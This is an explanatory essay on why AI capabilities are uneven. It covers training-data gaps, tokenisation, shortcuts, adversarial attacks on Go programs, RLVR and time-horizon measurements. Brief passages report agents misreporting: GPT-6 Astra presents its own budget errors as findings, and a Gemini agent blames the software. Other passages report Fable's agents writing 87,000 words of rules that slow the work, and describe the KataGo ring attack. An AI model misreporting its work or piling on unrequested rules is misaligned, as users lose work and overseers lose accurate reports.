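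On the board that was one move from finished, the network made a few pointless moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already in order. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so its confidence did not indicate that they were wrong.

Almost every random board is thoroughly scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million random boards has about a 72% chance of containing no such board. Only three starting boards are solved or one move away, and the chance that the training set included any of them was about one in 3.5 million.

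Yet the network could make the last move, and did so correctly at the end of nearly every long game. Every solution passes through a board one move from finished, so the training data contained that move a million times. But no line of text in the data began with an almost finished board. An easy puzzle was therefore an unfamiliar kind of prompt for the network, although a person would see it as just the end of a hard one.

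People find a board harder the more moves it needs, but the network's accuracy instead rose with the number of similar cases in its training data. If this explains the failure, adding some short games to the training data should fix it. The experiment shows that gaps in training data are enough to make the boundary irregular, but not how much of the unevenness in large models comes from such gaps, because those models learn from far more varied data.

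### Common tasks and common answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of 2 turns "cat" into "ecv". Anyone who can decode shifts of 1 and 3 can also decode a shift of 2. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *Embers of Autoregression* that GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, although the prompt named the shift and gave an example.

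GPT-4 also decoded at least half the sentences with a shift of 13, and fewer than 3% with any other shift. In C4, a public collection of web text, 1, 3 and 13 are the three most common shifts. Writers use 1 to explain the cipher, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on web forums use 13 to hide text. McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern in arithmetic. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When they asked it to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

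GPT-4's performance didn't match frequency exactly. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have differed from C4, which is plausible. But outsiders can't inspect that data, so anyone could explain away such a mismatch this way.

They also predicted that a model would do better when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. Suppose a model decodes unreliably, and the coded letters favour "emit" over "time" by four to one. If "time" is 20 times as common in ordinary text, a system that combines both kinds of evidence will prefer "time" by five to one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences and 13% of unlikely strings of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

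This also helps explain why wrong answers can look convincing. One coded sentence said that something was not exactly planned from the beginning, but GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Reasoning models have since removed much of this effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks. But the gap returned when the tasks got harder, for example when every word in a list to be sorted began with the letter i. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

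o1-preview also sometimes used more reasoning tokens on rare tasks, even when its accuracy barely changed. It scored 100% when forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second task. A current model that can run Python can decode any of the 25 shift ciphers with a few lines of code.

### Rare programming languages

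*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 programming problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. The best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. The models also had to solve them in five languages that people invented largely as curiosities. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, and a Whitespace program consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The best score in any of these five languages was 11.2%, even though each prompt included the language's documentation.

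GitHub has about 685,000 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 86 labelled Befunge-98. The models' lower scores in the two rare languages fit the idea that models do worse where they have less data. But the best score was higher in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, even though Befunge-98 has fewer projects. These languages are also hard by design; Befunge-98 programs, for example, run around a two-dimensional grid. A human Python programmer would struggle with them too. The study has no human scores, so the drop from Python alone doesn't show that the models are jagged in the strict sense.

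Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the problems to coding agents, which could edit files, run programs as often as they liked and submit up to three answers. Between them, the two studies tested GPT-5.4 on Brainfuck under four sets of conditions:

| Conditions | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One answer, with the documentation | 2 of 80 |
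| Up to five rounds, with error messages | 5 of 80 |
| Agent with tools, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 of 80 |
| Agent with tools, free to use another language to generate Brainfuck | 79 of 80 |

The last step made the biggest difference. Someone writing Brainfuck has to remember what each memory cell holds and where the program's pointer is, and one small change can break the whole program. The strongest agents avoided this by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck, though nobody had told them to. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted 1,884 characters of handwritten Brainfuck, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters, which passed every test.

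The trick also worked with JavaScript or Rust in place of Python. The agents had turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, so they could use skills from well-covered parts of their training data. Weaker agents couldn't do this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of 80 problems when researchers gave it a written description of the method, and it reached 64 only when they gave it working Python code to build on.

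Models with similar scores on ordinary tests also differed widely where coverage was thin. On SWE-Bench Verified, where models repair problems in well-known Python projects, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 78.2%. On average across the four rare languages in the second study, Kimi K2.5 scored 11.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 99.7%. A buyer who needs an agent for a company's in-house programming language would learn little from the SWE-Bench Verified scores.

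Missing knowledge of rare facts is harder to compensate for, because a model can't derive an obscure date from its other knowledge, though it may be able to look it up. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, find that failures on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge persist even though average performance has improved. It is hard to measure how much of this is due to how often the facts appear in training data. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about little-known subjects, but had to estimate that frequency from a public collection of text, so its findings about frequency are correlations.

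### Skills learned one at a time

Frequency could also produce gaps through the order in which a network learns. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a network's knowledge consists of many separate pieces, each of which it has either learned or not. They call these pieces quanta. A network learns the most useful pieces first, and usefulness falls off steeply, so that the share of examples needing the *k*-th piece is

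p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

If α is 0.4, the hundredth skill is needed about 630 times less often than the first. Suppose that a network has to meet a skill in τ different examples before it can learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of the *k*-th skill, so the network learns every skill up to number *n*, where

n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1))

With the same α, a model trained on ten times as much data learns about five times as many skills. The loss falls smoothly because there are many skills and each new one matters less than the one before.

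Michaud and colleagues trained networks on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks were equally hard, but some appeared more often than others. The networks learned them suddenly, one after another, roughly from most to least frequent. A half-trained network would have been perfect on some subtasks and no better than chance on others that were just as simple.

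The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on single tokens in models of up to 6.4 billion weights. On a few tokens the loss fell sharply at a particular model size, which fits the theory, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens draws on several skills at once. This explanation may be true, but it makes the theory much harder to disprove.

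If a skill needs a minimum number of different examples, repeating the same data won't help with rare skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) includes this in its version of the theory. A developer who has used up the available text on a subject would need to find or generate new examples, because a bigger model or another pass through the data would not provide them.

Frequency may be only part of the explanation. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares Michaud and colleagues' model with a "domino" model, in which a network finishes learning one skill before starting the next. The domino model fits some published scaling laws better, but both models give clearly wrong results when α is 1. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) also cites the possibility that broad training supplies the prerequisites for narrower skills.

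In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models of 410 million to 13 billion weights on 91 simple tasks at intervals during training. The models first reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models and a minimum of 0.64. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words and picking facts out of a passage, and multi-step arithmetic came near the end. Tasks that combined two skills, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", usually came after the separate skills.

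Two of the models had very different training data, one mostly ordinary language and the other with much more code. If frequency alone set the order in which models learn tasks, the orders for these two would probably differ a lot. The general agreement suggests that prerequisites and simplicity also matter. However, the agreement depends on how learning is measured. The orders no longer agreed when Liu and colleagues recorded when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score, so some of the agreement may only reflect that certain tasks are harder to score highly on.

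If models learn skills in a shared order, that would help explain why models from different developers have the same weak points, as they did on Humanity's First Exam. It doesn't explain why those weak points seem odd to people. Children also learn to copy before they learn arithmetic, and a model's abilities look uneven only where models learn skills in a different order than people do. All 91 tasks used text, and the two orders may be closer for text than for pictures.

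### What tokens and image encodings hide

A task that is easy for people can be hard for a model because of the form in which the model receives the input. People read words as letters, but a language model receives tokens. A tokeniser, the program that divides up the text, might split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" and pass the network a number for each. Those numbers don't show how many times the letter r appears. The network has to learn the spelling of each token from text such as dictionaries, rhymes and discussions of typing errors.

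GPT-4 could spell words that it received as single tokens, so tokens don't explain every mistake with letters. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to spell 1,000 such words, it got 99.9% right, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 got 99.8%. Models probably had difficulty when they had to use a spelling without first writing it out. That would explain why reasoning models, which can spell a word letter by letter before counting, make fewer of these mistakes.

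Pictures go through a similar conversion. Many models cut an image into small squares, for example 16 pixels on each side, and an image encoder turns the squares into lists of numbers for the language model. Developers have often trained these encoders to match pictures with captions. A caption like "two mugs on a table" rarely mentions which way the handles point, so this training does little to make the encoder preserve that detail.

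Shengbang Tong and colleagues tested this idea in *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024). They searched for pairs of pictures that looked clearly different but that CLIP, a widely used encoder, turned into almost the same numbers. They then asked simple questions about the differences, such as which way an animal was facing. People answered correctly for both pictures in a pair about 96% of the time. The version of GPT-4 with vision did so about 39% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers used the encoder to predict where the models would fail.

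Models have improved a great deal since then, but vision is still their weak point on Humanity's First Exam, and longer reasoning hardly helps there. This could be because the encoding loses details before the reasoning begins, or because the encoding keeps the details and the language model uses them poorly. The exam scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

In July 2026 the screenwriter John August spent several hours testing leading models on jigsaw puzzles and found the models "surprisingly terrible" at solving them (*Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles*, 2026). His informal tests can't show whether the models failed to make out the edges of the pieces or to plan where the pieces go. If the problem is how the image is encoded, a model that can run code should do better by measuring the pixels directly, as Claude Opus 5 did with the drawing of a machine part.

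### Shortcuts and incomplete maps

A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answer in common cases but is not the rule that determines the right answer. Training rewards a network for correct predictions, however it reaches them, so if a shortcut works on nearly all the training data, there is little pressure on the network to learn the rule.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, shows that a partial solution can perform well. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always gave legal directions that led to the destination, but they hadn't learned an accurate street map. When the researchers reconstructed the map that the directions implied, it included streets that don't exist, some of them running over the tops of others.

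The errors did no harm on ordinary journeys, but when the researchers forced the model off its route at about 1% of turns, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A human taxi driver who knew the city would find another way. Models trained on random wanderings instead of efficient routes handled detours much better, presumably because the wanderings covered streets and turns that a sensible driver would avoid.

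Language models take similar shortcuts in physics. The time a ball takes to fall in a vacuum doesn't depend on its mass, so changing the mass shouldn't affect a model's answer. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 35 families of problems, each made up of several versions with the same answer. In 12 of the families, changing an irrelevant variable cut the probability of the right answer by at least 39%. That figure comes from the version with the largest drop in each family, so it will include some ordinary variation from changes in the text. The model is also small and dates from 2024.

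A tester can catch a shortcut by breaking the pattern it relies on, as the detours did, but has to guess the pattern first. Taxi routes have a limited number of patterns to test, whereas ordinary language has an enormous number that usually, but not always, go with the right answer.

### How amateurs can beat superhuman Go programs

A system that does only one thing can also have an irregular boundary. KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, even though amateurs can beat their program.

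In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacking program lets KataGo surround a small group with a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo keeps playing as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. A reasonably good human player would see the capture coming. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top program. The attack also worked on other leading Go programs.

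KataGo learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself. Two copies of a strong program rarely build large rings, so its training probably included few of them, just as training on the 15-puzzle included few nearly solved boards. That would suggest training the program on rings as an easy remedy.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three remedies in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was adding ring positions to KataGo's training, which its developers had already done. The second was repeatedly training a new attacker and then retraining KataGo against it. The third was building a Go program on a transformer instead of KataGo's older type of network.

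| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but new attackers found other ways to win, most of them further variations on the ring. If the only problem had been a lack of examples, retraining should have helped more. KataGo seems to have learned a way of judging whether stones are safe that works for ordinary groups but fails for rings, and the extra training corrected particular rings without replacing the method.

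Go is a favourable case for defending an AI system against attack, because it has fixed rules, a clear winner and an unlimited supply of practice games. Most tasks given to language models have none of these advantages. But these attackers trained specifically against KataGo, and ordinary opponents would rarely find the weakness by chance, so how much such a gap matters depends on whether anyone is looking for it.

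### Practice where answers can be checked

The mechanisms so far mostly explain a model's weaknesses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may explain many of its strengths. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), calls verifiability "the new most predictive feature to look at" when judging what a neural network can learn to do well. His test is whether a model can practise a task, which means making a great many attempts, starting afresh each time and getting an automatic score for each.

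Mathematics and code meet all three conditions, but good advice to a grieving friend meets none of them in any simple way. Karpathy, in a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) also quotes, describes RLVR as a major new stage of training, in which models learn to break problems into intermediate steps. He expects abilities to improve sharply around tasks that can be checked, which makes their profile more jagged.

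The Olmo team's gains in competition mathematics fit this account, and Millidge uses it to explain Claude Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattacks. The K2 Team's results fit less well, because its largest model stayed weak at expert-level science despite practice in scientific reasoning.

Whether RLVR makes a model's abilities more uneven depends on how far the gains spread. If practice at mathematics improved everything equally, the abilities would remain as uneven as before. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 open models with extra training in reasoning and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not transferred their gains to other fields.

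Huan and colleagues trained copies of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model only on mathematics, some by reinforcement learning and others by imitating worked solutions. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other fields, while those trained by imitation often lost general abilities. So reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't have to narrow a model's abilities, and imitation may cause some of the narrowness that people blame on it.

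Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues found a limit to how far training on one subject improves others in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pre-training data, improved easily with training on other subjects. Performance on logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables, which are less common, improved substantially only with training on the same kind of task. If this holds for larger models, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards helps most where the pre-training data were already good, and the model falls further behind in the subjects those data covered poorly.

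RLVR can also make a model worse at some tasks, because it maximises the average reward over all tasks. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems half the time. If training raises its success rate to 70% on 90 of them and lowers it to 10% on the other ten, the average still rises from 50% to 64%. Wang and colleagues call this kind of loss "capability erosion". They report that performance on some problems, including single-step ones, fell during their experiments even as the average improved.

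Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, turn the idea of a trade-off into a general theory. They treat training as a fixed budget of changes to the weights and prove that if most of the budget goes to a few abilities, gains will be uneven. The proof assumes that an ability improves roughly in proportion to its share of the budget, but whether it does is most of what one would want to know. The theory allows for abilities that share parts, so that training one improves another. It also predicts that a bigger model with the same narrow training objective should get better overall and stay uneven, which researchers could test.

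The results from o1-preview suggest that reinforcement learning can also make a model's abilities more even. o1-preview was much better than earlier models at rare versions of common tasks, such as forming acronyms from the second letters of words, which OpenAI probably didn't have it practise. Working through a problem in steps helps with many tasks that nobody checks automatically. It helps less when a model lacks the relevant fact or can't make out the picture.

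### What a developer could predict before training

Developers could look for several of these causes before training. They can count how often a task appears in the data, and they choose the tokeniser, the image encoder and the tasks for reinforcement learning. Predicting particular failures from this information is much harder.

| Cause | What developers can check in advance | What they learn only from tests |
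|---|---|---|
| Rare tasks and answers | How often they occur in the data | Whether the model copes anyway |
| Order of learning | The order in earlier, smaller models | Where the new model stops |
| Tokens and image encodings | Which details the input leaves out or blurs | Whether the model can work round this |
| Shortcuts | A few patterns that somebody thinks to look for | Which patterns the network relies on |
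| RLVR | Which tasks carry rewards | How far gains spread, and what gets worse |

Bhatia could have worked out before training that his data would almost certainly include no nearly solved boards. He couldn't have concluded from this alone that the network would fail on them, because the data also lacked nearly all of the ten trillion scrambled boards, and the network solved those. To predict the failure, he would have needed to know that a new scrambled board is similar enough to the training boards and a nearly solved board isn't. One can make a good guess about this for a puzzle, but there is no agreed way to measure which new tasks in ordinary language are close enough to the training data.

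McCoy and colleagues came closer to a real forecast. They reasoned from how models are trained that GPT-4 would do worse on rare tasks and unlikely answers, and their tests confirmed it. Their reasoning gave the direction of the effect but not its size, so they could not have used it to predict 2% on a shift of 2 rather than, say, 40%. A developer can use the same reasoning to decide which tests to run first.

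A developer can use earlier models to estimate the order in which a new model will learn tasks. Liu and colleagues predicted how a model's accuracy on a combined task would change during training without testing the model on that task. They used its progress on other tasks that produced similar activity inside the network, and their predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. But the method requires the trained model's internal activity, so it can replace some tests but can't be used before the training run.

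Shortcuts are the hardest to anticipate. KataGo's developers could have searched its practice games for rings, but they would have needed a reason to look for rings rather than any of the many other shapes that stones can make. Another program discovered that rings mattered by playing many games against KataGo.

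## Whether unevenness fades as models improve

Developers can close many gaps once they know about them, for instance by adding nearly solved boards to a puzzle-solving network's training data. Many people therefore expect uneven abilities to fade as models improve. They may mean that models will become good enough at the tasks they now do badly, that the gap between their best and worst tasks will narrow, or that users will be able to predict what a model will get wrong.

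Each of these could happen without the other two. In this invented example, people score 70% at both checking contracts and reading floor plans, and an employer would accept that score from a model. The last column shows how often users can tell which of two tasks the model will get right, when it will get one right and the other wrong.

| | Contracts | Floor plans | Gap | Users who pick correctly |
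|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 75% | 50% | 25 points | 60% |
| Good enough at both | 98% | 70% | 28 points | 60% |
| Narrower gap | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 60% |
| More predictable | 75% | 50% | 25 points | 95% |

Whether a gap has narrowed can also depend on whether one compares the difference in scores or the ratio of failure rates. On the sixteen-fold test in Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 73.9% on vision. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 98.3% and 90.2%, so the gap fell from 18.6 points to 8.1. But GPT-6 Astra failed 3.5 times as often on vision as on the other tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra failed 5.8 times as often. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement. If so, neither calculation is the correct one. Someone who needs a model to read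 pictures will care most that the failure rate on vision fell from 26.1% to 9.8%.

### Toner's case for persistence

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Helen Toner of CSET argues that AI may keep improving and still fail in important ways. She describes models that got about half the questions right on a test of PhD-level science but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. In another of her examples, a Gemini model running an online shop couldn't click accurately and wrote a blog post blaming the software.

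Toner thinks several differences between tasks will keep progress uneven. One is how easily people can check the results, which limits where RLVR can be used. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy worked, and even a plan for a child's summer is hard to score, because parents have to weigh reviews, dates and where the child's friends are going.

Models also need context that nobody has written down. A programmer can paste a whole codebase into a model's context window. Toner's colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown works with several awkward websites and partly outdated guidance, and has to know whom to call when the rules don't fit. A longer context window wouldn't help much with her colleague's work. A model that could send emails and ask questions might learn the missing context as a new employee does, but Toner doubts that a system built for one university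 would work at the next.

Some users also face opponents. An agent on the open web may read text planted to give it false instructions, and a military system has an enemy, whereas scientists who use AI in their own laboratory have nobody trying to mislead it. Retraining KataGo stopped the known attacks, but opponents soon found new ones that worked.

Language models are obviously weak at physical work, but Toner is more interested in work that only seems purely mental. An event planner can do most of the job on a computer but will do it worse without walking round the venue. Robots can already run some experiments in materials science, but her husband's chemistry involves building parts, finding out why they don't quite work, and once taping a takeaway container to the equipment. She doubts that an AI system without decades of such tinkering could give the advice an experienced colleague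 gives over a video call.

Her last example is relationships. Models are already good at talking to one person by text, but she expects them to take a long time to match an experienced executive on a video call with people who all want different things.

These reasons make a lasting gap likely, but they don't show that models will stay bad at anything. Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, and says that models are probably improving in many of these areas too. She mainly argues that abilities will arrive at different times, and that the order matters. Coey (2026) argues in *On Jaggedness* that if abilities are very uneven, a model's average and best abilities will be far above human level by the time its worst ability reaches that level.

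### Reasons to expect unevenness to fade

If weak spots come from missing training data, developers can collect that data. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) think models lack abilities that leave few traces in text, such as monitoring one's own progress and changing a plan that isn't working. In one of their tests, three leading models from late 2025 wrote competent code for a chess practice app but kept filling it with impossible positions. Even after repeated feedback, one of them didn't check the positions with the chess library it had already loaded. The researchers propose training models on records of how people think, including spoken commentary, eye movements and brain activity. Nobody yet knows whether this will work, and they suggest about 500 hours of brain recordings as a first test.

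Ordinary progress may close such gaps first. Mineault and colleagues cite the ARC-AGI puzzles as an example of people adapting to unfamiliar rules better than models. But OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. This score isn't cleanly comparable with those of older models because, as MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra benchmarks analysis* points out, OpenAI tested Astra with software that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in its chart worked under less favourable conditions.

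The strategy video game Slay the Spire is a better example. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling at the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But a game has clear wins and losses, so Toner's argument would also lead us to expect rapid progress there.

Tools can compensate for a weakness without removing it, as when coding agents wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code. Using tools this way could make a system good enough while leaving the model inside it as uneven as before. Tools help less when the difficulty is deciding what a good result would look like.

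Coey doubts that people will keep an advantage even in taste and judgment. Models have already matched people at several skills that evolution might be expected to have made us better at, including recognising faces and producing language, and he sees no clear reason why scientific taste should be different. The comparison is suggestive, but developers had enormous numbers of labelled faces and written sentences to train on, and have far fewer records of good scientific judgment.

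### Whether AI systems will repair their own weak spots

The most ambitious argument that unevenness will fade is that once AI systems can do AI research, they can look for their own weak spots, devise training to fix them, and repeat the process until none remain. Toner says she often hears this view and that it may be right.

The process needs AI systems that can find new training methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to match a recent human discovery they hadn't seen, a technique in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. The test covered only one technique, and a later model might do much better.

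It also needs systems that notice their own weaknesses. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In a separate test by Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

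Human researchers could use AI to fix weak spots faster. Newsroom America also mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But faster research doesn't by itself provide a way to score work that is hard to check. If models are weak at a task because nobody can easily tell whether an attempt succeeded, an automated researcher will face the same problem. It would have to invent a good measure of success, which is close to what METR's staff asked the models to do.

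### Success on longer tasks

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, lets researchers compare models from different years. In *Measuring AI ability to complete long tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define it as how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Mineault and colleagues write this as t₅₀ and use t₈₀ for the equivalent at 80% success.

Suppose a model is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then falls exponentially, and

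t₈₀ / t₅₀ = ln(1/0.8) / ln 2 ≈ 0.32

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had ratios of about 0.3. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, the ratio has been about 0.2, so success falls off more gently than a constant risk would predict. For people it is 0.04. Mineault and colleagues describe all three cases with a curve that can be written as

S(t) = 2^−(t / t₅₀)^k

where S is the success rate on tasks of length t. A constant risk gives k = 1. They estimate k at about 0.68 for recent models and 0.36 for people. Between GPT-4 and Mythos, t₅₀ rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, a factor of 240, with no change in the shape of the curve.

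They interpret the difference in shape as a gap between models and people that hasn't closed since GPT-4. They suggest that people learn during a task, have sudden insights, and notice and correct their own mistakes. However, the shape shows only how fast success falls, not how high it is. People in METR's tests completed half the tasks that take about 90 minutes. Putting that figure and the model's 16 hours into the formula gives these success rates:

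| Task length | Mythos | People |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 98% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 90% | 55% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 37% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 20% |

By this calculation, the model does better than the human testers at every length in the table. Some testers may have given up on tasks they would have finished in a real job, so the figures may understate what people can do. Even so, the gentler slope of the human curve isn't evidence that people are more likely than the model to finish a long software task.

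The results differ for the three kinds of fading. Models can now do many tasks that were far too long for GPT-4. The contrast between shorter and longer tasks has stayed the same, since a model's success rate still falls from 80% to 50% when tasks become about five times as long. Because this pattern is stable, someone who knows a model's t₅₀ can estimate its t₈₀ quite well. That makes the average success rate more predictable, but it doesn't show which four-hour task the model will fail.

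The factor of 240 probably overstates the improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. So going from GPT-4's 4 minutes to 30 minutes, a factor of 7.5, was relatively easy, while going from 30 minutes to 16 hours, a factor of 32, required much more improvement.

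These comparisons are becoming harder to extend. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

### Tasks that depend on judgment

METR's horizon is based mostly on software tasks whose results a program can check. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that progress on checkable tasks remained exponential. However, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Further rounds of testing are needed to show whether that shortfall is shrinking.

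Other evidence also suggests that progress has been fastest where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1, but only on "verifiable tasks".

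Benchmark scores may also overstate how well models do everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use models. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The benchmark tasks and the staff's tasks differ in more than messiness, so the size of the ratio is hard to interpret. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, which would mean the gap is widening.

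Epoch AI has tested models on its staff's work, including graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong and colleagues report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. Fable 5.1 was given plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style and asked for a graphic to match, but it made a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

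Newer models have not closed this gap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that those two models and four others did not meet the standard for employees.

One weak spot did disappear. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the staff now partly automate that step. Testers have little reason to keep a task that models pass, but if they drop every such task, the remaining ones will always make the models look weak.

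Models can also continue to differ in their strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. GPT-6.2 Astra then came first overall on a test covering 11 fields, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) still found it bad at software engineering. Because the tests differ, they don't show whether the weakness shrank between versions.

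### Mollick's account of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, a business professor, co-wrote the 2023 study of the "jagged technological frontier". In April 2025, he called the best models a form of "Jagged AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence with gaps (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said they were unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to work out where they could be used.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses the same label but describes different faults. He defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and considers Fable 5.2 "almost" there. It still falls well behind people in some areas, but no longer mainly because of simple errors or made-up facts.

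Mollick asked Fable to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable researched all 35 major works on the reading list, and neither Mollick nor other AI models found any major errors. But its first version was a joyless 15-week website with tests, and its next was a childish game about ringing bells. Its interpretations of the poems were confident but didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. Fable could fix each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

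凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news report on Mollick's experiments, describes how a larger project failed. A team of agents led by Fable built 328 virtual 3D worlds in two days, and Mollick then told it to stop making new ones and polish those it had. Within days its output had fallen to about ten worlds a day, because the agents had set up a bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules.

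Mollick's account suggests that models have become good enough at many tasks, but that their remaining faults may be harder to anticipate. Most people can catch an invented date by looking it up, but only someone who knows and likes poetry would see that an accurate poetry course is dull. Mollick wasn't always sure whether the model lacked taste or he had failed to say what he wanted.

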